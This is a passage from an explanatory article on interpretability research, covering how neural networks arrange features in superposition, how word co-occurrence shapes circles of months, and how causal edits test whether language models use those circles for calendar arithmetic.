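That threshold also depends on how sparse the data are. From the losses that Chen and colleagues give, storing five equal features in a pentagon produces about 0.24 times the loss of dropping one of them, or 0.047 per feature. If one feature is r times as frequent or important as the others, the loss is about 0.047 × (4 + r) for a regular pentagon and about r for dropping that feature. Dropping it therefore gives a lower loss only if r is below about 0.2, half the threshold that Elhage and colleagues found. The thresholds differ because Chen and colleagues assume that features never fire together. When features sometimes do, the loss rises more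 for the pentagon than for the two opposed pairs, since the pentagon contains five pairs of nearly opposed arrows.

### How chance affects the shape

So far the argument depends on training finding the best arrangement. Chen and colleagues examined whether it does, using six identical features in two dimensions. They proved that regular polygons with four, five or six corners are critical points, where the loss has no slope in any direction, so training can stay near one for a long time. The hexagon stores all six features and has a loss of 0.0482. The pentagon stores only five and has a loss of 0.0687, about four fifths of it from the missing feature.

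In their experiments, training moved from squares to pentagons but never from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 30% lower. They say this step may be possible but improbable. If training stops at the pentagon, the model fails to represent one of six equally important features, and the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one. The missing feature may even keep a short arrow, because a sufficiently negative bias keeps that arrow from affecting the output.

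These experiments don't show how often ordinary training gets stuck this way. Chen and colleagues started some runs close to a square to watch the shape change, and chose the other starting points by a statistical sampling method. Larger networks might also get stuck less often, since Elhage and colleagues found training much harder in two dimensions than in three.

The amount of data also affects which arrangement is most probable. Chen and colleagues calculated this by counting each possible setting of the weights according to how well it fits the examples, and found that the most probable arrangement changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The hexagon fits better, but it requires precise values for the sixth feature's two coordinates and bias. The pentagon leaves those three numbers largely free, so many more settings of the weights produce it, and with few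 examples this outweighs its worse fit.

Unrelated features can also end up sharing a neuron (a single entry in the list of activations) by accident, even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The weights are random before training, so two features may have their strongest connection to the same neuron. Training then strengthens both connections. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen when training includes a penalty that favours few active neurons, or when the activations are noisy.

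For example, suppose a model has 256 features and 4,096 neurons, and each feature starts out most strongly connected to a random neuron. A given pair of features has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing a neuron, so about eight of the 32,640 pairs will share one. If one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down, the ReLU removes the interference, and training does little to separate them. Each feature then has half a dimension, although thousands of dimensions are unused. A researcher who took shared space as a sign of low importance would misjudge both features.

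### A general theory of the shapes

*Spectral Superposition* describes all these shapes with one matrix, the frame operator F = WWᵀ. For any direction u of length 1, the dot product of u and Fu is the sum of the squared dot products of u with every feature's arrow. This sum measures how crowded the direction is, and it is also the denominator in the formula for feature dimensionality.

The paper illustrates F with five concepts in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a horizontal plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposed pair on the vertical axis. The crowding is 1.5 in every direction within the plane and 2 along the axis. Each arrow has a squared length of 1, and dividing that by the crowding gives a share of 2/3 for each hand sign and 1/2 for each side of the coin. Reordering the features scrambles a table of their dot products but leaves F unchanged,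 so F can reveal the groups without prior knowledge of which features belong together.

The main theorem applies to networks that use all their space, meaning that the features' shares add up to the number of dimensions. In these networks, each arrow must lie entirely in one eigenspace of F, a set of equally crowded directions, and the arrows in each eigenspace must cover it evenly. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the shares added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. The fit was slightly worse for very sparse features, a few of which spread across several eigenspaces. This may limit the theory's use for language models, whose features are probably very sparse.

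Because the theorem depends only on the weights, it also holds when features differ in importance. But the main experiments gave every feature the same importance and firing probability, so they can't show how differences in either would affect the geometry. Different shapes can also cover the space equally evenly. If two arrows at right angles to each other are added to a triangle in the same plane, each of the five arrows has a share of 1/(1.5 + 1) = 2/5, as in a pentagon.

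*Spectral Superposition* also distinguishes two reasons for features to share space. Unrelated features may share it because they rarely fire together, and related ones, such as the days of the week, may share it because the model represents the relations between them. In the example, the triangle of rock, paper and scissors represents a relation in which each beats one of the others. The triangles in the networks of Elhage and colleagues consist of unrelated features. Finding a triangle in a network therefore doesn't show why its features share space.

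### Categories as polytopes in language models

Language models also appear to contain polytopes, with related concepts at their corners. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the unembedding layer of Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. This layer holds a vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and the model scores possible next words by taking the dot product of its final activations with each vector. Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. "Owl", for example, comes under "bird", which comes under "animal".

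They reported that the members of a category form a simplex, a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. "Mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" would be the corners of a tetrahedron. They also found that the part of the "bird" vector that separates birds from other animals is at right angles to the "animal" vector. Moving the activations from "bird" towards "fish" should therefore change which kind of animal the model mentions without making it any less likely to mention an animal. The final version of the paper extends the tests to LLaMA-3 and describes categories more generally as polytopes.

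These polytopes differ from the ones in the toy networks. In a toy network, four features are packed into three dimensions as a tetrahedron, whose corners surround the origin so that the four arrows cancel. The four kinds of animal all share the "animal" component, which moves their tetrahedron away from the origin. Their arrows span four dimensions, so the arrangement saves no space. Even the smaller Gemma model, Gemma 2B, has 2,048 dimensions, so four concepts don't have to crowd together. The four kinds of animal are also alternatives in one category, whereas the toy features fire independently. The value of 3/4 for a toy tetrahedron therefore can't be read here as a share of scarce space.

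*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply by Golechha and co-authors, argues that the results on polytopes and right angles are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Unrelated or random sets of concepts can show similar patterns. Simplices don't require related concepts, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. Four random directions in 2,048 dimensions form a nearly regular tetrahedron, because the angle between any two is typically within one or two degrees of 90.

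The right angles can arise just as easily. Suppose, to simplify, that a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and that four animal words have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The "animal" vector is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If the first two words are birds, the "bird" vector is (½, ½, 0, 0), and subtracting "animal" leaves (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). The dot product of this difference with "animal" is 0, so the two are at right angles. The same holds for any two of the four words, whether or not they have anything in common. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions give almost the same result, because they are nearly at right angles to one another.

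A convincing test therefore has to check for something random vectors would lack, such as similar vectors for concepts that are close in the WordNet tree. In a talk on their paper, Park and colleagues compared the similarities between Gemma's vectors with distances in the tree and with the similarities between shuffled vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes another limit of their method, which covers only concepts that are single entries in the model's vocabulary and so excludes "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. It also distinguishes showing that a method can recover and steer a concept's category from the stronger test of whether an edit fits with the rest of the hierarchy.

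In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) traced a hierarchical geometry that random vectors wouldn't produce to word co-occurrence. They confirmed that words closer together in the WordNet tree appear near each other in text more often than their individual frequencies would predict. In the curve they fitted to an example with organisms, this excess falls by about 70% with each step along the tree. They proved that if the excess depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls steadily with it, PCA will separate broad branches before narrow ones. For the organisms, the first component is roughly the same for every word. The second separates plants from animals, the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and later ones separate "daisy" from "poppy".

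Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec, an early set of word embeddings that depends only on which words appear near each other, and in the unembedding layer of Gemma 2B. They conclude that the hierarchy in the geometry is real but doesn't require a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. For the same reason, the large spread between plants and animals doesn't show that the model prioritizes this distinction. Broad distinctions may well have more training importance, since they help predict many words, but word2vec produces the same order without choosing between outcomes.

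## How co-occurring features form clusters and circles

Almost all the toy networks so far learned from features that occur independently, but words in text are correlated. "December" appears near "Christmas" much more often than it would by chance. Nava and Wyart traced a hierarchy in word embeddings to this kind of co-occurrence. Co-occurrence can also produce clusters of related words and circles like the one the months form in language models.

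### Two features that always fire together

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on sets of correlated features, which all fire on the same inputs but vary independently in strength. The networks placed these features at right angles to one another when there was enough room, and side by side when there was less. With the least room, they merged the features into a single component, which records roughly the features' average strength and loses the differences between them.

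We can see why by returning to two equally important features that share one dimension. Suppose that each fires on one input in ten. The network can store them as an opposed pair, store one and drop the other, or merge them by giving both an arrow of length 0.71 in the same direction. The expected losses are:

| Arrangement | Features fire independently | Features always fire together |
|---|---|---|
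| Opposed pair | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Store one, drop the other | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Merge the two | 0.031 | 0.008 |

If the features always fire together, representing them as opposite arrows gives wrong readings every time. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 produce readings of 0.2 and 0. Merging the arrows produces a reading of 0.7 for both features, which is much closer.

Importance and firing probability are the same in both columns, so co-occurrence alone explains why the best arrangement in one is the worst in the other. Co-occurrence also makes feature dimensionality harder to interpret. Each merged feature has a dimensionality of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, the same as a feature in an opposed pair, but the network loses the distinction between merged features.

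When three correlated pairs of features shared a plane, very sparse features formed a hexagon with partners at neighbouring corners. As the features fired more often, the partners moved closer together until they merged. Features that never fired together tended to end up on opposite sides, where the ReLU removes their interference. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the whole network was in superposition. Two features may therefore be at right angles only because they often fire together, not because either is important enough to have its own dimension.

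### Interference that helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues replaced the synthetic features with real words. After removing function words such as "the", they took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input is a bag of words, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, but not their order or how often they occur. The network has the same form as Elhage and colleagues' network, and the loss weights every word equally.

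Before the ReLU, the network's reading for word i is

|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the second is interference. In the earlier networks interference was an error to avoid or filter out. But if word j usually occurs together with word i, a positive overlap between them raises the reading for i mostly when i is in fact present.

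If two words always occur together, a network can represent both with the same arrow, of length about 0.71. When the words occur, each adds 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are 1. Two separate arrows of length 1 would give the same readings, but they would take up twice the space and need larger weights, with squared lengths that add up to 2 instead of 1.

With real words, for example, the reading for "Christmas" is about 0.2 instead of 1 when no other word is in the input. Words such as "December" and "day" raise the reading, and interference improves the result in 81% of the test passages that contain "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false "Christmas". When "December" appears without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias keep the reading low.

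The effect is stronger for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, which are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. Prieto and colleagues measured recovery with R², which is 1 for perfect readings and 0 for readings no better than always giving the average. These words scored above 0.5 in ordinary passages but close to 0 when each was the only word in the input. Someone who tested the words one at a time would conclude that the network had hardly stored them, although it recovers them fairly well in the contexts where they normally occur.

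A meaningful cluster doesn't show that the network represents its words accurately. In a network with 200 dimensions, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, even though the network reconstructed many of them poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters. A word's place in a cluster reflects which words it appears with in text, and the network can learn this before it can represent the word accurately.

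January co-occurs more often with December and February than with August, and PCA on the raw lists of ones and zeros, with no network involved, puts the twelve months in order around a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, PCA on the months' arrows gave the same circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. No two months' arrows were at right angles, but a linear readout that has no ReLU and can choose its own reading directions still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

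The strength of the clusters depends on the network's width and on weight decay. They were distinct at 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and returned when training included weight decay. This is partly because weight decay shrinks weights, which favours projecting the words onto shared components. If each of 10,000 words has an arrow of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 10,000, but if all the words are projected onto 200 shared components, the total is only 200. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, features fire independently, so there are no shared components to use, and strong weight decay reduced the number of stored features instead.

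Passage length also matters. When each input covered more text, a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output, because longer passages contain stronger patterns of co-occurrence. Experimenters choose both the passage length and the weight decay, and changing either can make a cluster sharper without making any word more important.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle mathematically for word embeddings such as word2vec. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. In a good approximation to word2vec, training makes the dot product of two word vectors match

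Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance predicts and negative if they do so less often.

The main assumption is that this number depends only on the interval between two months, so the entry for January and February is the same as the entry for November and December. If C(d) is the entry for two months that are d months apart, counting around the calendar, then C(d) = C(12 − d). Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant.

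The principal components of the word vectors are the lists of twelve numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. (PCA first subtracts the average, which removes the list whose entries are all equal.) To find them, number the months from 0 to 11 and try the list whose entry for month j is cos(30°j). For month i, the multiplication gives

Σ C(d) cos(30°(i + d)), with d running from 0 to 11.

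The cosine of a sum can be split up:

cos(30°(i + d)) = cos(30°i) cos(30°d) − sin(30°i) sin(30°d).

The terms with sin(30°d) cancel, because d and 12 − d have the same value of C and opposite sines. What remains is λ₁ cos(30°i), where

λ₁ = Σ C(d) cos(30°d).

So the table does only rescale the cosine, by the factor λ₁. The same steps work for the sine, with the same factor. The two components therefore have equal weight, and together they place month i at

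√(λ₁/6) × (cos 30°i, sin 30°i),

which is a point on a circle, 30 degrees on from the month before.

Writing out the sum shows what the size of the circle depends on:

λ₁ = C(0) − C(6) + 1.73[C(1) − C(5)] + C(2) − C(4).

Each term in λ₁ is the difference between the entry for a shorter interval and the entry for a longer one. If writers began to mention months together more often at every interval, and all the entries rose by the same amount, λ₁ wouldn't change. The circle's radius therefore measures how much more often near months occur together than distant ones.

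Faster waves satisfy the same equation, with steps of 60 degrees per month, then 90, and so on. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave has the largest factor and dominates the picture. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve describes the fall well. With many evenly spaced points, the radius of the nth circle is then proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)),

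where σ is the distance over which the curve falls to about 37% of its value, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. For σ = 0.3, or 1.8 months, this gives

- a₁ = √(0.6/1.888) = 0.56
- a₂ = √(0.6/4.553) = 0.36
- a₃ = √(0.6/8.994) = 0.26

The second circle goes round twice a year, so January and July share a point on it. The faster waves add ripples to the main circle that help separate neighbouring values. The radius of the main circle doesn't determine σ, because a σ of 0.1 (just over half a month) and a σ of 1 (six months) both give an a₁ of about 0.43.

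*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the theory on 17 million words of Wikipedia. A single average for each interval between months accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months. The first two components should have had equal factors, but theirs were 2.17 and 1.59. The next two had factors of 0.88 and 0.76. If we average within each pair, the first circle is about 1.5 times as large as the second, close to the formula's ratio of 1.55 for σ = 0.3. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

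The same circle appears in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B when a prompt ends with the name of a month. But Karkada and colleagues say their theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute size. A researcher therefore has no reliable baseline for calling a particular circle unusually large.

### Why a common word doesn't get a bigger circle

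In the networks of the earlier sections, frequent features usually got more room. In this theory, frequency cancels out. Dividing the top and bottom of Mᵢⱼ by PᵢPⱼ gives

Mᵢⱼ = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ).

Suppose that "March" and "April" each make up 0.02% of the words in a text and occur together three times as often as chance predicts. Then R = 3 and Mᵢⱼ = 1. In a second text, each month is three times as common, but the two still occur together three times as often as chance predicts. PᵢPⱼ and Pᵢⱼ are both nine times as large, so R and Mᵢⱼ are unchanged, and the two texts produce circles of the same size.

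A word can even lose its place among related words when it becomes more common for an unrelated reason. "May" appeared 19,115 times in the text that Storan and colleagues used, about six times as often as a typical month, mostly because it is also a verb. They kept only the 3,129 occurrences that looked like dates. Suppose that the month of May occurs near "April" at three times the chance rate and the verb does so exactly at the chance rate. For all occurrences together, R is the average (3,129 × 3 + 15,986 × 1)/19,115 = 1.33, and the entry falls from 1 to 0.28, which weakens the link between "may" and the other months. Removing the occurrences that didn't look like dates raised the average match with the predicted positions from 0.90 to 0.96.

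The kind of text can matter more than the amount. Storan and colleagues extended the theory from cycles to other symmetries, including those of a sphere, to explain why language models arrange stars and constellations like a globe of the sky. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, how often these names co-occurred had almost no correlation (0.01) with how close the objects are in the sky. In four guides for stargazers, with only 131,000 words between them, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.45, and the word vectors roughly reproduced the celestial sphere. The guides describe the sky region by region, whereas an encyclopaedia often uses the same names in other senses.

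### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle, in the right order, after the data on how often months occur near each other is deleted. In a co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between the months' vectors even came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

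The information was still present in how often the months occurred near other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Any set of vectors that places the months correctly relative to hundreds of such words will also place them correctly relative to one another. When the researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months still appeared in order. They did not when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

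Deleting the block of entries for the twelve months hardly changes the yearly wave, and the months keep their places on it. For a rough estimate, suppose that 1,000 words are seasonal, spread evenly over the year, and that the entry for any two of them is c times the cosine of the angle between their dates. The factor for the wave is then 1,000c/2 = 500c, and the deleted block contributes at most 12c/2 = 6c, or about 1%.

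The limited number of dimensions is essential here. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the whole table, including the zeros. With only 1,000 dimensions, training keeps the patterns with the largest factors, which are the ones many words share.

In this example, adding more seasonal words makes the yearly wave more likely to survive compression but doesn't enlarge the circle of months, whose radius stays at √c. The presence of the circle is therefore some evidence that time of year is useful for predicting many words, which is a kind of training importance. But it is little evidence that the names of the months are themselves important.

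### More room can remove the circle or preserve it

The bag-of-words network and the theory of word embeddings give different results when there are many dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features with the same cyclic correlations as the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposed pairs, and with twelve, each had its own dimension. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the angles between the months' vectors also approached 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grew. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the circle remains even when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are words.

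This is because the two kinds of training reward different things. The bag-of-words network has to output which words are present. If every word has its own dimension, it can do this perfectly, and any overlap between "January" and "February" would cause errors when one occurs without the other. Words overlap when the network has too few dimensions to give each its own. Word embeddings have to reproduce the table M. If the entry for "January" and "February" is 1, the best dot product is 1, and vectors at right angles would give 0. More dimensions let the embeddings match the overlap more exactly.

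In the bag-of-words network, a circle therefore shows that the months don't have dimensions of their own. By the reasoning from the first toy networks, this is slight evidence against the months being important or frequent. Roman numerals, which are rarer than months, fit this pattern. Prieto and colleagues report that the first ten kept their ordered arrangement after the months had lost theirs, although they state the reverse in an appendix caption. In word embeddings, a circle shows that co-occurrence depends on the interval. It doesn't depend on a shortage of space, so it isn't evidence for or against priority.

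Language models are trained on neither task, but predicting the next word probably has more in common with the second. Words that appear in similar contexts lead to similar predictions, so some overlap is useful even when the model has room to avoid it. Language models use attention to pass information from one word to another. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the attention between words, averaged over a large body of text, correlates strongly with how often they occur together. This may be another reason co-occurrence so strongly affects the geometry of real models.

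Comparing models of different widths trained on the same text could help separate the two explanations. If the circle of months weakened as the models got wider, it would look like a response to limited space. If it stayed the same or became more regular, it would look more like a copy of the text's statistics.

### Shapes that come from a task

The shapes come from co-occurrence in word embeddings, but from the task in some other networks. Prieto and colleagues explain this difference by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is there. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a city's longitude, which a linear readout can recover from the activations.

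The first example is a network that receives two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and predicts which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. No pair of cities appears more than once, so the data contain no co-occurrence pattern to copy. The network could solve the task by subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's, and its activations suggest that it learned to represent those coordinates. A linear readout trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, and plotting the predictions produced a recognisable map.

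The second example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. If each number is an angle on the clock, adding numbers means adding angles, and the sine and cosine of the sum can be computed from the sines and cosines of the two angles. The network learned to represent these sines and cosines, so its representations of the numbers lie on circles. Again, no pair of numbers occurred more than once.

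To test whether the networks used these shapes, Prieto and colleagues edited the vectors that represent the cities and numbers. First, they kept only the part that holds the coordinates, or the sines and cosines, and removed the other dimensions, more than 90% of the total. Separately, they removed only that part and kept the rest.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on the map | Accuracy on the clock |
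|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value-coding part removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding part therefore has most of the causal importance in both networks, though removing the other dimensions also lowers accuracy by several points.

Value-coding also changes what length means. If a feature records presence, a longer vector can mean the feature is more intense. If it records longitude, a larger number means the city is further east or west, not that it matters more. Stretching a cosine beyond 1 doesn't make it stronger either, because no angle has a cosine above 1.

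The two kinds of circle can look alike when plotted, although one reflects the statistics of text and the other is used in a calculation. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether neighbours on the shape also occur together in the data. This test works for the cities and the clock numbers, where the training data contain no such pattern. It can't distinguish the two kinds for the months in a language model, because months co-occur in calendar order and the model may also have to work out which month comes five months after November. To learn whether the model uses its circle for that calculation, researchers have to intervene on the circle and see whether the answer changes.

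## Days and months in language models

The circle of months in a language model could be a mere by-product of the text statistics that Karkada and colleagues describe. Later layers could also use it to identify which month the text mentions, or the model could do calendar arithmetic by moving around it. Researchers have tested these possibilities on small open-weight models, whose activations anyone can inspect and edit. Days and months are the best-studied case of how a shape in activation space relates to causal importance.

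### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for circles in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and in Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from the French company Mistral. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped each autoencoder's latents by the cosine of the angle between them. For each group, they reconstructed the activations using only that group's latents and applied PCA to the result.

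In GPT-2, three of the groups held the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles of days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, and the circle widened along it, so the shape was closer to a cone.

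A group like this might be a single two-dimensional feature or two simpler features that lie side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with features for different dog breeds. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. To test for independence, they looked for the rotation at which one coordinate gives the least information about the other. To test for parts that take turns, they looked for the narrow band around a straight line that contains the most points. If two features take turns, every point lies on one of two axes, and a band along one axis contains all the points where that axis's feature is active, which may be half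 of the total.

Seven days placed at the corners of a regular heptagon fail both tests for reducibility. However the heptagon is rotated, a point's horizontal position allows at most two heights, so the coordinates are far from independent. And no narrow band can hold more than two of the seven corners.

Engels and colleagues combined the two measures into one score and used it to rank 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, though the months fell to 105th under another formula. The researchers had already picked out the three circles by eye, so the ranking mainly confirms that the test can detect them. They didn't know whether the other high-scoring groups had meanings they had missed.

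A high rank indicates an irreducible shape, not importance. The test uses only the positions of the points, so a group would get the same score even if every later layer ignored it.

### A circle without the skill

Engels and colleagues then gave the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven intervals make 49 weekday problems, and twelve months and twelve intervals make 144 month problems. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month got a higher score than all the others. Besides GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they tested Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta.

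| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents days and months in clear circles, but it does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic. A researcher who saw only its activations might have concluded that it was equipped for such problems. The circles come from what the model learned about text, and they don't help it solve these problems.

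The two larger models can solve many of the problems, although neither can solve the same arithmetic in plain form, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. Both models have the circles, but GPT-2 has them too, so their presence doesn't show that they contribute to the answers.

### Changing January to April

A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each word in the prompt. In "Four months from January is", the circle that represents the starting month is therefore at the position of "January". In each layer, the model can copy information from earlier words to later ones, and it predicts the next word from the list at the last position.

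Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at that position to their five largest principal components and fitted a linear readout that puts each month at its proper angle on a circle. They then moved the point from January's angle to another month's, such as April's, and set everything else at that position to its average over all the prompts, so the angle was the only information about April in the edited activations. If later layers use the circle to determine the month, the model should now favour "August" over "May".

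In the early layers of both models, the edit shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a real prompt about April. It usually worked better than copying in only the five principal components from that prompt.

Editing a circle found by SAE clustering worked nearly as well as editing one fitted to the calendar problems themselves. On weekday problems in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, editing the fitted circle put the new answer's logit an average of 2.58 above the old answer's, while editing the SAE circle put it 2.01 above. A lead of 2.01 makes one word about 7.5 times (e^2.01) as probable as another. The clustering didn't use the calendar problems, so the SAE circle can't have come from fitting a readout to them.

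The researchers also moved the point to positions it would never normally occupy, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. If so, distance from the centre has little effect on which day the model starts from, and a larger circle wouldn't imply more causal importance.

These edits are strong evidence that the circle causally affects the model's answers to calendar problems. Because the edits removed everything else at the position, they show that the circle is sufficient for later layers to identify the month, but not that it is necessary. Engels and colleagues removed the rest because other parts of the activations might carry the same information and interfere with the edit.

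The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Haim and McNamee (2026) showed this in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* with the same month problems, of which Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 95%, 85% and 70% correctly. To change January to February, they subtracted the average activations for "January" from those for "February" and added the difference at the position of "January". This shifted the answer when done in roughly the first two thirds of the layers but had little effect in later ones. In the last third, they had to edit the last position instead, using differences between prompts with different answers.

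The same switch occurred when they edited the number of months, and in problems about days and clock times. These edits changed the activations as a whole, so they don't isolate the circle's effect. But they show that a word's activations lose most of their effect on the answer once the last position has copied the relevant information.

### Six plus eight is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not do this arithmetic on the circle, which would mean turning August's point through six steps of 30 degrees to reach February. Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic do something similar to that rotation.

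The researchers located the addition by looking for a small part of the activations that carries a single piece of the problem. For the month problems, eight dimensions out of 4,096 were enough. For example, copying only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. Just before the MLP, a processing step in layer 18, such copies at the last position gave the predicted answer in 93% of tests for the starting month and 97.5% for the number of months. After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer itself could be copied instead. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

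Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to appear. But they searched only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a small circle. Their stronger evidence comes from copying activations between month problems and ordinary sums.

When researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a month problem, the model tended to answer "February". For month problems, this worked about as often as the model normally solved them. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model output 14. Over 60% of such copies produced the expected number or that number plus 100, and none produced the name of a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar problems never involve the hundreds digit.

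The sums also differ between problems that have the same answer. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March, but copying from the first produces 3 and copying from the second produces 15. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so that circle alone couldn't have produced the difference.

The model uses circles of numbers for the addition. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, explains that each circle records the remainder after division by a different number. The circles Feucht and colleagues found have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic. The table compares three of them with a circle of twelve months, which the model doesn't appear to use for the addition.

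| Period of the circle | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers 14 and 2 are the same with a period of 12, so the model would get February directly. They differ with periods of 5 and 10, so the model needs a further step to turn 14 into February.

The circles with shorter periods make the sum more precise. On a circle with a period of 100, 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart, but on one with a period of 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the right answer.

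Those two neurons belong to a set of 28, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, that contribute to all four kinds of problem the researchers studied. The researchers tested the set by switching it off, then by switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with calendar and clock intervals limited to one full cycle.

| Problem | Unedited | The 28 neurons off | All the others off |
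|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The 28 neurons clearly have a strong causal effect on the model's answers to these problems. The model also has other ways to reach an answer, since without these neurons it still gets the month right much more often than the 8% expected from guessing.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to control the sum directly. They found the directions of the number circles using addition problems alone, then set the circles to a chosen number during a calendar problem. Setting them to 6, for instance, should make the model answer "June". This worked on average, but only after they increased the radius of the circles tenfold, and it still failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". Ordinary text doesn't produce activations with circles that large,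 so this is weaker evidence than the copying experiments. Goodfire describes its account as "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

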